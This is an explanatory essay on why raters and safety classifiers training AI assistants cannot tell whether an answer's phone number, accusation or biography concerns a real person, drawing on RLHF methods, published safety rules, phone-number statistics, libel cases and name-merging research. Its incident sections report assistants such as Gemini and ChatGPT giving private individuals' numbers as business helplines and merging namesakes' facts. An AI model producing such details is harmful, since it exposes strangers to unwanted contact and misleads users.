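# Why raters cannot tell whether an AI answer describes a real, identifiable person

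## What a rater sees when an answer names a person

AI assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. After this first stage of training, a model continues a passage well but does not reliably answer questions, turn down dangerous requests or leave a stranger's home address out of a reply. To get this behaviour, developers pay people to judge answers and then train the model on the judgements. Research papers call these people labelers, annotators or raters.

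Raters look out for personal information, among other things. They mark down an answer that discloses something private about a real person, because the developer wants fewer answers like it. But raters have only the text, which is enough to recognize a swear word but not to tell whether a phone number belongs to anybody, or to whom.

### How a rating becomes training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used human raters to train InstructGPT, an early assistant built on its GPT-3 model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters and trained the assistant in three steps. First, the raters wrote good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next, the raters ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs (six from four answers, 36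 from nine), and the researchers used these pairs to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a rater would prefer. Finally, the assistant wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The score is a single number. In the usual formulation, if r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

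P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. When one leads by two points, the predicted chance that a rater prefers it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. If raters regularly rank answers with a phone number below answers without one, phone numbers come to lower an answer's score. The reward model's inputs are the prompt and the answer, without a telephone directory or the raters' reasons. A low ranking leaves the same record whether the rater thought the number looked private or made up.

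The last training step used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model applied whatever it had learned about names and numbers, from some 33,000 prompts with ranked answers, to answers about people no rater had considered.

Raters also judge whether a single answer breaks a rule. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes such a scheme for a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops tests for AI systems. Three raters label each prompt and response as violating or nonviolating, the majority decides, and the labels help to train a group of evaluator models that then grade whole AI systems. The model card for Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes a related classifier that developers can run in live products on what users type, what the assistant replies, or both. It returns "safe" or "unsafe", with a category code for unsafe content. Developers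 can use such verdicts as a filter or as a further source of reward in training. Either way, the final verdict has only two values, and a rater who thinks the right label depends on whose number it is has to pick one of them or pass the item on.

### One answer, five histories

The rater's screen shows the user's prompt, one or more answers and a set of written rules. Depending on the project, the rater may also have a time limit for each item and a search engine. The rater cannot see the text the model learned from or the computation that produced the answer, and has no way to contact the person named in it.

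Suppose a user asks about N., a dentist in a small town. The assistant gives a mobile number for N. and adds that N. once received a fine for false billing. The assistant could have arrived at this exact answer in at least five ways.

The model may have copied both the number and the fine from a page in its training data, perhaps a local news report with contact details underneath.

The model may have guessed correctly. If the practice's mobile numbers differ only in their last two digits, and the training data contained some of them, the model could have guessed N.'s number from the pattern. The fine could also be a correct guess, since billing fraud is a likely detail in a story about a dentist in trouble. The 2023 blog post *5 Thought Experiments, From PII Leaks to AI Bombing* gives the example of an email address in a common format, such as first initial and surname at a popular mail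 provider, which has a fair chance of being right.

The model may have made up both details. In that case, the number may be unassigned, or it may belong to a stranger, whose phone rings when the user tries to call N.

Finally, every word may be true of somebody else called N., also a dentist, in a different small town.

| History | Who answers the phone | Did the fine happen? | Who can come to harm |
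|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from a training page | N. | Yes, if the page was right | N. |
| Guessed correctly from a pattern | N. | Yes | N. |
| Invented, number belongs to nobody | No one | No | N., if N. exists, through the accusation |
| Invented, number belongs to a stranger | The stranger | No | The stranger through the calls, N. through the accusation |
| True of a namesake | The namesake | Yes, to the namesake | Both |

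The two details may have different origins. The model could have copied the number and invented the fine, which may be the worst combination for N., because it attaches a working number to a false accusation.

A model can copy from users' conversations as well as from web pages. *5 Thought Experiments, From PII Leaks to AI Bombing* points out that developers also train on what users type, so a model could pick up a private number from someone else's conversation, or a group of users could plant one. In 2023, the post described it as impossible to determine whether a model had produced an address because it occurred in the training data or because the format was common, and noted that the two look identical to the user. Researchers who have the training data can sometimes match a string to its source, but raters don't have that data.

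To label the answer about N. on the facts, a rater would need to settle five separate questions.

A rater cannot tell from an answer alone whether anyone fits the description. An unassigned phone number and a stranger's number look equally invented, and the model may have produced them in the same way, but only calls to the stranger's number can disturb someone. The same uncertainty applies to N., since a user can ask about a dentist who does not exist and still get an answer.

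A rater may not be able to tell from a name which person an answer is about. If the details belong to a namesake, the answer exposes the namesake and wrongly accuses the person it is meant to describe. For example, a rater checking a claim that a dentist was fined may search the name, find a news report of the fine, and take it as confirmation, when the report is about the namesake and is the source of the mix-up.

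It hardly matters to N. whether the model copied the phone number or guessed it, because N. gets the calls either way. It matters a good deal to the developer, because removing a page from the training data may stop the model from repeating a copied number but will not stop it from producing one it can work out from neighbouring numbers.

Even with the name removed, "a dentist in a small town" may fit only one person, and any resident would know who. A rater in another country does not know how many dentists the town has. None of the five histories settles whether a reader can identify the person, because that depends on what else the reader knows or could look up.

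The phone number does N. the most harm if it is right, whereas the accusation about the fine does the most harm if it is wrong. A rater who marks the whole answer "privacy violation" gives both problems the same label, though nearly opposite facts would justify the two complaints.

### What the published rules turn on

Several developers have published the rules or aims that people and classifiers use to judge answers. A rater can apply a rule about the form of the text just by looking at the answer, for example to see whether a string of digits has the format of a mobile number. If a rule depends on facts about a real person, somebody has to find out those facts.

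The oldest of these standards is that of Ouyang and colleagues, who wanted answers to be helpful, honest and harmless. By honest they meant that the model should not fabricate information or mislead the user, and by harmless that it should not cause people physical, psychological or social harm. Whether an answer that gives N.'s mobile number meets these definitions depends on facts about the number. If the number is private, the answer does harm, and if the model invented it, the answer is dishonest. A rater might therefore rank the answer below one that gives no number, without knowing which fault it has. But N. may print the number on the surgery door, in which case the answer gives the user what they wanted and that ranking is a mistake. The definitions give a rater no way to tell these cases apart.

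OpenAI's screening of the raters did not test whether they could recognise a real person in an answer either. Candidates had to flag the same texts as sensitive that the researchers had flagged, and the paper lists toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental and political content. High agreement on this test means that rater and researcher react alike to a text, but it is no evidence that either knows whose phone number they are looking at. The researchers did take one direct measure on personal information by filtering it out of the customer prompts in their training set, so that the model would not learn customers' details.

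Later documents from the large laboratories address the model's behaviour more than the rater's task. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a formal framework for model behaviour. In the overview to the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits itself to safeguarding people's privacy in their interactions with AI. The same overview gives sharing "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" as an example of an "execution error". It therefore treats privacy and damaging falsehood separately, while the single label on N.'s answer combines them. Applying either passage depends on the facts. The remedies OpenAI lists for execution errors, which include avoiding factual mistakes and expressing uncertainty, are for the assistant to carry out and do not instruct a rater to check. A rater who wanted to apply the passage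 on inaccurate information would first have to know that the fine never happened.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a long statement of the values it wants its assistant, Claude, to have. The document sums up the company's aim as a model that is "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". Honesty and care for others are both relevant to N., but how they apply depends on the facts of the case. The summary is too general to include a test for phone numbers or an instruction to look one up.

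Classifiers need something closer to a test, and the wording has changed. An earlier privacy category in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* ruled out "sensitive, personal information about private individuals", so the result depended largely on who the person was. A small-town dentist is presumably a private individual, so the mobile number would count, and the fine probably would too. Llama Guard 4 follows the MLCommons hazard categories, and Meta now defines a privacy violation as nonpublic personal information that could undermine someone's physical, digital or financial security. Under this definition, the number may still count if N. does not publish it. The fine mostly falls under defamation instead, a separate category for false statements likely to injure a living person's reputation.

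Ghosh and colleagues give the fuller version of the MLCommons rule, which explicitly allows publicly available information and lists as examples home and IP addresses, log-in credentials, bank-account numbers and credit-card details. To apply the definition, a rater must know whether the information appears publicly elsewhere ("non-public") and whether a real person is affected ("someone's security"). But the examples are kinds of string, and a rater can recognise a card number by its format alone. Under a strict reading, the same answer about N. is not a violation if nobody has the number or if N. advertises it, but it likely is one if the number is N.'s private line or a stranger's. A rater who cannot tell these cases apart will presumably rely on the examples, which do not include mobile numbers.

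The MLCommons defamation rule has a similar gap. A damaging statement about a living person is acceptable if it "appears to be true" and unacceptable if it is "verifiably false". The first test depends on how the text reads and the second on what somebody could establish, so an invented fine for false billing, told in the flat tone of a news item, can meet both. The rule also exempts fictional characters and people who died at least 25 years ago, so the verdict on N. can depend on whether N. is a real person.

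Ghosh and colleagues list eight principles for judging responses, but none includes an instruction to look up the person named. Raters should judge the response and use the prompt only for context. They should give the assistant roughly the latitude of a search engine for common knowledge, but not for details such as bank account numbers, even when these are online. Raters tend to mark a truly ambiguous text as benign. If a text is borderline and they cannot decide, they should flag it for further review. Under that guidance, they could either mark N.'s number as benign or flag it. The only principle that mentions accuracy covers medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, and under it raters should disregard accuracy.

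Meta acknowledges part of the difficulty in its card for Llama Guard 4. It warns that judging some categories may require factual, up-to-date knowledge, and recommends more complex systems where those categories matter greatly. It gives defamation, intellectual property and elections as examples. It doesn't mention privacy, although judging whether information is nonpublic requires knowledge of the world just as judging whether a claim is false does. Since these are only examples, Meta may not have meant to leave privacy out. Still, a developer who followed the list would add fact-checking for defamation, such as the fine, but not for privacy, such as the phone number.

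Judging by form is still defensible for a benchmark that compares one system with another. Raters can do it quickly and consistently, and one stated purpose of the MLCommons guidelines is to reduce variation among raters. Ghosh and colleagues also write that their categories apply to hazardous content in responses, and that they did not develop them to assess "the risk of actual harm". The label becomes misleading when a developer reads it as a finding about a person. A rater who marks N.'s number as a violation has recognised a string that looks personal, but may not know whether the number reaches anyone.

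## Whether anyone fits the description: invented details that belong to real people

A rater who suspects that the assistant made up N.'s mobile number still has to consider privacy, because an invented number can belong to a stranger. It is possible to estimate how often that happens.

### How often an invented number reaches someone

A North American phone number has a three-digit area code followed by seven digits. The first of those seven can only be 2 to 9, which leaves 8 million combinations. Eight prefixes (211, 311 and so on up to 911) are short codes for emergency and other services, and each rules out 10,000 numbers. An area code therefore has 7.92 million valid numbers.

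The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, reports in *Numbering Resource Utilization in the United States* (2026) that phone companies held 1,787 million phone numbers at the end of 2024, and customers were using 1,038 million of them, or 58.1%. The executive summary gives 53.1%, presumably a misprint, as it does not match the FCC's own table.

That share leaves out blocks of numbers that no company holds yet, so it is too high for a number picked from a whole area code. Montana gives a better estimate because the entire state has a single area code, 406. Customers there use 2.936 million of the 7.92 million valid numbers, or 37.1%. If a model picked a valid 406 number at random, the number would have a little more than a one in three chance of belonging to a customer.

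Answers often contain more than one number, say for a surgery, a mobile and a fax machine. If p is the chance that one invented number reaches a subscriber, and the numbers are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of three does so is

1 − (1 − p)^3

For Montana this comes to 75%. A rater who assumed that three invented 406 numbers all belonged to nobody would be wrong three times out of four. The same formula gives quite different results for other kinds of block:

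| Where the invented number falls | One number reaches a subscriber | At least one of three does |
|---|---|---|
| Rural blocks that companies report separately | 9.2% | 25.1% |
| Anywhere in Montana's area code | 37.1% | 75.1% |
| A block that a company holds in Montana | 46.3% | 84.5% |
| A block that any US company holds | 58.1% | 92.6% |
| A block that a US mobile company holds | 79.7% | 99.2% |

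Which row applies depends on how the model makes up numbers. A model trained on real phone numbers will probably start an invented one with digits that are common in its training text, and those mostly come from blocks that companies hold. That would make the lower rows of the table more realistic than assuming a random draw from the whole area code. But if N.'s small town is remote enough, fewer than one in ten of the local numbers may have an owner.

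The right-hand column also assumes that the three numbers are drawn independently. Numbers in one answer often share their opening digits, and then they tend to be either all in use or all unused. In an extreme case, where half the blocks are full and half are empty, three numbers from the same block have a 50% chance of reaching anyone, compared with 87.5% for three independent numbers. The percentages also overstate the chance of disturbing somebody at home, because the FCC's count includes businesses, and an office with a switchboard may have many numbers.

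A model can also start from a real phone number and get it slightly wrong. In most populated areas, phone companies receive numbers in blocks of 1,000 that differ only in their last three digits, and customers use 61.7% of the numbers in such blocks. Getting exactly one of those three digits wrong can produce 27 different numbers, and on average about 17 of them would belong to another customer. A number miscopied this way is therefore more likely to reach a stranger than a random Montana number is.

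A phone number can also change owners. When a customer gives up a number, the phone company normally keeps it out of use for 45 to 90 days, or up to a year if the customer was a business, and can then give it to somebody else. About 72 million US numbers were in this waiting period at the end of 2024. An invented number that reaches nobody on the day of the rating may therefore reach somebody a few months later, and a number that the model copied correctly from an old page may now belong to someone with no connection to N.

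A rater can rule out only a few phone numbers by sight. A local number that begins with 0 or 1 is not valid, and the hundred numbers from 555-0100 to 555-0199 are reserved for films and novels. Nearly all other numbers look as though they could be in use.

For email addresses, the calculation can only be rough because the big providers do not publish their customer lists. A provider gives each address to only one customer, so the chance that an invented address has an owner grows with the number of people who might have wanted it. An invented address might combine a common first name and a common surname, without digits, at one of the largest free providers. If 10,000 people share that name, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of having signed up for exactly that address, somebody almost certainly has it. If only ten people share the name, the chance drops to about 1%. Adding a birth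 year or a few random digits would lower it further.

An email address at N.'s own practice normally works only if the practice has created it, however common N.'s name is. But when the model combines N.'s name with a popular free email provider, mail sent to that address may well reach someone, probably another person with the same name. The sender and recipient may not notice the mistake right away.

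### Helplines that turned out to be private phones

Since 2025, several people have found out that an AI assistant was giving out their phone number as a company's. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists one such case in its database of AI incidents, *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025). A user in the UK asked Meta's WhatsApp assistant for a train company's contact details, and the assistant gave a private individual's phone number.

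The OECD's entry classes this as a malfunction that led to a breach of privacy. Its AI-generated summary uses the phrase "mistakenly disclosed", which suggests that the model had the number stored somewhere. But the owner would have received the same message if the model had put the digits together by chance, and the summary doesn't give the number's origin.

A case from March 2026 has more evidence behind it. Eileen Guo describes it in *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke*, the Slovenian version of her article for MIT Technology Review. A stranger messaged Daniel Abraham, a software engineer in Israel, on WhatsApp to ask for help with an account at PayBox, an Israeli payment app. When Abraham asked how the stranger had found him, the stranger sent a screenshot in which Gemini, Google's assistant, advised contacting PayBox's customer service on WhatsApp and gave Abraham's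 private number. Abraham does not work for PayBox, and a PayBox representative told Guo that the company has no customer service on WhatsApp.

The WhatsApp helpdesk in Gemini's answer did not exist, so nobody fitted the description, but the number belonged to a real person, Abraham. Checking whether the helpdesk was real would have exposed the error but would not have identified him.

Abraham then searched for his number and found that someone had posted it in 2015 on a local question-and-answer site, which may explain how Gemini came to produce it more than a decade later. The posting is stronger evidence of copying if few people's numbers are online. If one number in ten is online, a number Gemini produced by chance would be found there only a tenth of the time, so the posting is fairly strong evidence against chance. It would be much weaker evidence if half of all numbers were online.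 Guo does not give such a figure, and she reports that the exact mechanism is difficult to establish.

Repeating the question produced different mistakes. When Abraham asked Gemini how to reach PayBox, it gave him a third person's WhatsApp number. When Guo asked, it gave her the number of a separate credit-card company that works with PayBox. A randomly invented number would be unlikely to match a business partner's, so that answer looks like a real number attached to the wrong company. Abraham's number may have reached the answer in a different way.

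The most persistent case involves a 39-year-old Spanish engineer whom Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre*, calls only Fernando. In August 2026, an angry customer of an online pharmacy messaged him on WhatsApp to demand a refund for an order that had not come after eight days. When he explained that he was a private individual, she apologised and sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, one of Google's models, gave his number as the pharmacy's. Other people wanted a used mountain bike, a place to have a car cleaned, or news of an order of mangoes in Toledo. By October, at least eight strangers had written or called. Where Fernando could find out which assistant had given them his number, it was mostly Gemini Flash. A Russian man looking for work as a cook had got it from ChatGPT, which presented it as a restaurant's.

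Fernando told Pérez Colomé that, as the messages kept coming, he began to doubt that the models were simply making the number up. The arithmetic partly supports him. A Spanish mobile number has eight digits after the opening 6 or 7, so there are on the order of 100 million possible numbers. If ten million people each contacted one of those numbers at random, the chance that at least one subscriber in the country would hear from eight or more of them would be only about one in 44,000.

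Pure chance is therefore a poor explanation for Fernando's calls, but the number could still be invented, because a language model favours some sequences of digits over others and can make up the same number repeatedly. The AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo, as reported by Pérez Colomé, takes the view that the number is a complete hallucination, meaning that the models made it up. The same article also suggests that the models took it from real business pages. That would explain why two companies' models gave the same digits. It would less easily explain why they gave them for such a range of businesses, unless the number appeared on many unrelated pages, for example as a sample that a web designer forgot to replace. Fernando has had the number since 2021, so an earlier owner could also have left it on a page. The models could also have produced it by miscopying a similar number, if that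 number appeared often enough in the text they drew on. No public evidence shows which explanation is correct.

Nobody knows how common such cases are. Guo mentions a Reddit user who complained of getting calls for about a month from people looking for a lawyer, a designer or a locksmith, allegedly because of Google's AI, but she could not verify the story. She also reports that customer queries about generative AI to DeleteMe, a company that removes personal data from the internet, rose by 400% in seven months, to several thousand. According to its co-founder Rob Shavell, some customers find their own correct details in an answer, while others find plausible but wrong details about another person. DeleteMe sells a remedy for this problem, and the queries are not confirmed incidents, so the figures are better evidence of growing worry than of growing harm.

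In all three cases, the answer would probably have passed a privacy check. A rater would have seen a business name and a customer-service number, which companies want people to have. Guo describes another incident that looks much worse. Meira Gilbert, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, asked Gemini for her colleague Yael Eiger's contact details and received Eiger's private phone number, which Eiger had put online the year before for a workshop. A rater who saw that answer would at least notice a named individual next to a phone number. Abraham's number was just as private, but the answer presented it as PayBox's.

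### Whom an invented story is about

Dialing a phone number reaches its subscriber whatever anyone believes, but with a name or a description, it matters whom readers think it refers to. An English libel case established more than a century ago that readers can mistake an invented character for a real person.

*Hulton & Co. v. Jones*, decided by the House of Lords in 1909, concerned a newspaper article about English visitors at a motor show in France. The writer placed one "Artemus Jones" on the terraces with a woman who was not his wife, and joked that nobody would have taken him for a churchwarden at Peckham, in London, from the way he behaved. The case note *E Hulton and Co v Jones* records that the writer had made up the name and knew of nobody who had it. But a real Artemus Jones, a barrister in North Wales, sued the newspaper's owners and won.

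The note *Hulton and Co v Jones* points out that the barrister was not a churchwarden at Peckham or anywhere else. The newspaper still lost, even though this mismatch might suggest that the piece was about another man or no one. Lord Loreburn, who led the judges as Lord Chancellor, held that a publisher could not defend itself by proving that it had meant no harm or had meant someone else, and that its remedy was "to abstain from defamatory words".

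According to the headnote (the summary at the top of a law report) of *Jones v Hulton (E.) & Company* (1909), lack of intention to defame the claimant is no defence if "reasonable people would think the language to be defamatory of the plaintiff". The court considers how an ordinary reader would understand the words, so it does not matter that the writer knew Artemus Jones was invented.

Lord Justice Farwell had taken a slightly different view in the Court of Appeal, in *Jones v E Hulton and Co*. He thought the barrister had to prove that the newspaper had published the piece of him, by showing either that it meant to or that it was "careless whether it fits the plaintiff or not". His friends' belief that the piece was about him was not enough. But Farwell, too, thought that the real question was what the words meant, fairly read in their circumstances, and that a publisher who had never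 heard of the claimant could still be liable.

The case applies quite directly to N. Suppose a user asks for a made-up example of dental fraud, and the assistant picks a name, a town and a fine for false billing. If a dentist with that name practises in that town, patients who read the example may well think it is about their dentist, even though the assistant, like the newspaper's correspondent, had no one in mind. A few wrong details, such as the dentist's age or the year of the fine, might not stop them from thinking so, just as the churchwarden detail did not stop readers in the newspaper case.

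The chance that an invented name belongs to a real person depends on the name, though less simply than with email addresses. A very common name almost certainly belongs to somebody, but readers have no reason to pick out one of the many people who share it unless the text adds a town or a profession. An unusual name often belongs to nobody, but if it does belong to somebody, readers who know that person will think of them immediately. The headnote describes Artemus Jones as an unusual name, and both the writer and the editor had believed he was fictitious.

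A rater is in much the same position as that editor. The MLCommons defamation rule exempts fictional characters, so the rater has to decide whether a character is fictional. If the user asked for a story, the answer will look like fiction, and the rater will reasonably apply the exemption, just as the newspaper's staff reasonably thought they were printing a joke about an invented person.

The comparison is limited because the newspaper's large readership made it likely that someone who knew the barrister would see the piece, while an assistant's answer may have a single reader in another country. *Hulton* is also an English decision about one element of libel, and a claimant has to deal with others, including the falsity of the statement. The narrower point useful to a rater is that readers may recognise a real person in a character the author invented.

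### Whether a fabrication can be harmless

One could object that a privacy label should require a disclosure. Someone who reads that a pharmacy has a certain WhatsApp number learns nothing true about Fernando, whose name, job and address do not appear. If the model invented the digits, it didn't use his data either. Nobody calls an accidental wrong number a breach of privacy. On this view, the answers about the pharmacy and PayBox were inaccurate, and raters should mark them down for that, not for privacy.

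The objection is right that an invented number reveals no secret, but an answer containing one can still take away the control people want over who can reach them. Fernando had to deal with a refund claim, a job application and a series of calls, however the models arrived at his number. He could stop the messages only by blocking each sender or giving up the number.

The comparison with misdialling also leaves out the possibility that an assistant gives many users the same answer. Suppose 1,000 users ask for the same helpline and one in ten calls the number they get. If the assistant invents a new number each time, and 37% of the numbers have an owner, about 37 people receive one stray call each, which is no worse than ordinary misdialling. If it gives everyone the same invented number, there is a 37% chance that one person receives all 100 calls; otherwise nobody is called. The average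 number of stray calls is the same in both cases. A rater who sees only one answer cannot tell whether other users were given the same number.

Users can also be harmed. One woman sent Fernando an enquiry about a gynaecological laser treatment, along with her name and profile photo, because she thought she was writing to a clinic. The stranger who contacted Abraham wanted help with a payment account, and a less honest owner of the number could have taken advantage of that. In both cases, the assistant's mistake led users to give private information to the wrong person, and none of that information was in the answer a rater would have judged.

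The objection hardly applies to an invented accusation such as N.'s fine, which does harm because it is false.

The objection is still partly right. An invented phone number that belongs to nobody wastes the time of a user who tries to call it, but it disturbs no one else, so marking it as a privacy violation protects no particular person.

The purpose of the number also matters, and a rater can judge that from the text. Few readers will try a number that a detective dials in a short story. But if an answer presents that number as a pharmacy's WhatsApp line, it directs users to message whoever owns it.

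## Which person is meant: shared names and merged biographies

Even a name known to belong to a real person may belong to several people. When an answer's wording fits more than one person, it is unclear which one is meant, and the same sentence can be true of one and false of another. This would be the case with N.'s fine if the person fined was really a namesake.

### How many people share a full name

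The US census counts first names and surnames but not full names. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) confirms that the published tables contain no combinations, so anyone who wants to know how many people share a full name has to estimate it. If first names and surnames were independent of each other, the estimate would be

people with the full name = people with the first name × share of the population with the surname

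Suppose N. is called Michael Smith. Michael is the most common first name in the United States, shared by about 3.4 million Americans, according to *Michael, John, James, David* (Braverman, 2026). Smith is the most common surname, and *How Common Is the Last Name Smith?*, a web page based on the census tables, puts it at 792.79 per 100,000 people. Applying that rate to the 3.4 million Michaels gives about 27,000 Michael Smiths.

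Adding a town and an occupation reduces that number sharply. The table below assumes that one person in 1,600 is a dentist, that N.'s town has 20,000 inhabitants, and that people's names are unrelated to their town or occupation. It uses a population of 299 million, the base implied by the surname figures. The right-hand column is for a first name a hundredth as common as Michael and a surname a hundredth as common as Smith.

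| Who fits the description | Expected number, Michael Smith | Expected number, rarer name |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone in the United States | 27,000 | 2.7 |
| A dentist in the United States | 17 | 0.002 |
| Anyone in the town | 1.8 | 0.0002 |
| A dentist in the town | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |

These are averages over many towns. A figure of 0.001 means that roughly one town in a thousand of this size has a dentist called Michael Smith. If a user has met the dentist they are asking about, 0.001 is roughly the chance that the town has another dentist with that name. With an average of 1.8, about 16% of such towns would have no Michael Smith, 30% would have exactly one, and 54% would have two or more.

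First names and surnames are not independent. Between 2.8 and 3.4 million people have the first name James, so multiplying the frequencies of the two names gives at most 27,000 people called James Smith. KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, reports 43,712, which is also an estimate. The higher figure fits the observation in Hot Air's *Why aren't there more John Smiths in the U.S.?* (2013) that Smith occurs with James and Charles more often than chance predicts, while John Smith is rarer than expected. The data files for FiveThirtyEight's *Most Common Name* include adjustments for name pairs, taken from an article by Lee Hartman, and surname counts by ethnicity.

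Ethnicity can matter more than parents' taste. The U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026) reports that 91% of people named Garcia identify as Hispanic. Suppose a first name occurs only among Hispanic Americans, who are about a fifth of the population. Multiplying the frequencies of the first and last names would then give less than a quarter of the actual number of Garcias with that first name. The same article reports that 16% of men have one of the ten most common male names, while a little under 8% of women have one of the ten most common female names. A woman's first name therefore usually narrows the search more than a man's.

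The estimates could therefore be wrong by a factor of two, or of four or five for some names. Errors of that size hardly matter for the comparison a rater needs, because the estimates of 17 dentists and a thousandth of a dentist differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

### What a rater's search can show

Suppose an answer describes a dentist named Michael Smith but gives no town, and the rater finds a news report that a dentist of that name was fined. About 17 dentists in the country have that name. If the answer is equally likely to be about any of them, the chance that the report is about the same dentist is about 6%. If the answer also gives a town and the report matches it, the rater has much better evidence, provided the model attached the right town to the right dentist.

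Finding nothing is also weak evidence. Suppose a rater starts out 90% sure that the dentist exists, and that a search finds four out of five real dentists. After an empty search, the chance that the dentist exists is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1) = 64%

The rater should be less sure than before that the dentist is real, but the dentist is still more likely to be real than not. This calculation also assumes that the rater can easily tell when a search has found nothing about the dentist. That is hard with a common name, because the search will nearly always return somebody.

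*The SemEval-2007 WePS Evaluation* (Artiles, Gonzalo and Sekine, 2007) measured how many people such search results mix together. The researchers collected up to 100 web pages for each of 30 names and had annotators sort the pages by person, which gave an average of 46 people per name. All 99 pages for Dekang Lin, a computer scientist, were about one man, whereas the 100 pages for William Dickson covered 91 people. The researchers had expected less ambiguity, because an earlier set of names, chosen in much the same way, averaged about 11 people each. They concluded that ambiguity varies unpredictably from name to name.

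The annotators read the pages in search-result order and used dates, relatives and occupations to decide whether each page was about a person from an earlier page or someone new. The researchers told them to be conservative. The annotators set aside about 15 of the 99 pages per name because the page lacked either the name or enough information to identify the person. This left fewer than two pages per person, so there was little to compare. The paper doesn't report how often annotators agreed, so the error rate of their sorting is unknown.

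The computer programs of the time did worse. The researchers scored them from 0 to 1 for keeping different people apart and for keeping one person's pages together. The best of 16 programs scored 0.78. A rule that assigned every page to a different person scored 0.61 and beat nine of the programs. Current language models would presumably do much better, but they cannot supply a birth date or an employer that a page leaves out.

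The names in this test came from Wikipedia, a scientific conference and relatively common names in the US census. Someone like N. may have no web page. If a namesake has one, a rater will find only the namesake.

### A true report about another man

In November 1939 the English Court of Appeal decided *Newstead v London Express Newspaper* (reported in 1940), a case about two men with the same name. The Daily Express had printed a photograph of two women from a bigamy trial. According to The Spectator (1939), the caption began with "Harold Newstead", a 30-year-old "Camberwell man" who had been jailed for nine months and "liked having two wives at once". All of this was true of a barman who lived in Crofton Road, Camberwell, in south London.

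But a second Harold Newstead, also about 30, worked in his father's hairdressing business in Camberwell Road. He sued, and told the court that many of his friends had thought the paragraph was about him. The newspaper denied that it had meant him or that readers had thought it did, according to LawTeacher's *Newstead v London Express Newspaper* (2019).

The trial judge held that the newspaper could not defend itself by proving that the words referred to another real person and were true of him. The jury then had to decide whether reasonable people would think the words meant the hairdresser, but the jurors could not agree. They put his damages at one farthing, a quarter of an old penny, but the judge entered no judgment for either side because they had not settled that question. According to the summary of *Newstead v London Express Newspaper Ltd*, the Court of Appeal also rejected the newspaper's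 defence. According to The Spectator, the appeal concerned only whether there should be a new trial.

In the Artemus Jones case, the writer believed he had invented the man, whereas the Express had a real person in mind and reported the facts about him correctly. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice du Parcq thought it might be right to remind a jury that a district can contain several people of the same name, and that a reasonable reader does not ignore the parts of a description that do not fit. A "careful and precise" publisher might therefore avoid liability, but not merely by showing that he had taken care and meant well.

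More than half of towns of 20,000 people have at least two Michael Smiths, so a careful reader might consider that there could be a second one. Few readers would expect a second Harold Newstead, and the Express had given them no reason to look for one.

The Spectator thought the decision unreasonable, because a newspaper would now have to add so much description to a name that nobody could mistake its owner for anyone else. "Barman, of Crofton Road" would have cleared the hairdresser, but it would also have told readers where the barman lived. The same difficulty arises for an AI answer. Adding N.'s street protects N.'s namesakes, but the MLCommons rules list home addresses among their examples of private information, so a rater may mark the answer down for including it.

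The case also indicates that this question can require a lot of evidence. The jurors had heard about both men and still could not agree on which one readers would think the words described. A rater who sees only the answer may not know that a second man exists.

### Biographies assembled from several people

The Express paragraph was true of one man, but a language model can write a paragraph that is true of nobody, even though each fact in it is true of someone with the right name. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) studied how this happens and why the usual fact-checking methods miss it.

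Researchers picked 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by an average of 4.6 people. For each name, a search program retrieved five short Wikipedia passages, and a language model wrote a biography from them with citations. The passages kept their page titles, which often distinguish the people, as in "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)". Even so, one of Meta's Llama 2 models wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date is the swimmer's, but the death date belongs to a Dick Hanley from American football. A reader would wrongly conclude that the swimmer died in his thirties.

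A standard measure of accuracy, FActScore, gives this paragraph full marks. It breaks a text into short statements, called atomic facts, checks each one against Wikipedia, and reports the share that Wikipedia supports:

FActScore = supported facts / all facts

Wikipedia's page on the footballer Dick Hanley supports the statement that Dick Hanley died in 1970. A rater who checks one fact at a time can miss that the answer is about the swimmer of the same name. Checking citations has the same weakness, because a rater may find that every cited page supports its sentence and still miss the mix-up.

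Chiang and Lee's corrected measure, D-FActScore, restores that link in three steps. It first puts facts into one group if a reader with no outside knowledge would think they were about the same person. Next, it finds the real person whose Wikipedia page supports the most facts in the group. Finally, it checks every fact in the group against that page alone:

D-FActScore = facts supported by the page of their group's best match / all facts

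In another biography, a model began by describing the explorer John Hemming, then gave him the school of a second John Hemming and the physics degree of a third. The biography scored 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore.

Three freelance fact-checkers applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models. They also counted how many people each text seemed to describe and how many it really drew on:

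| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2, 13 billion parameters | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

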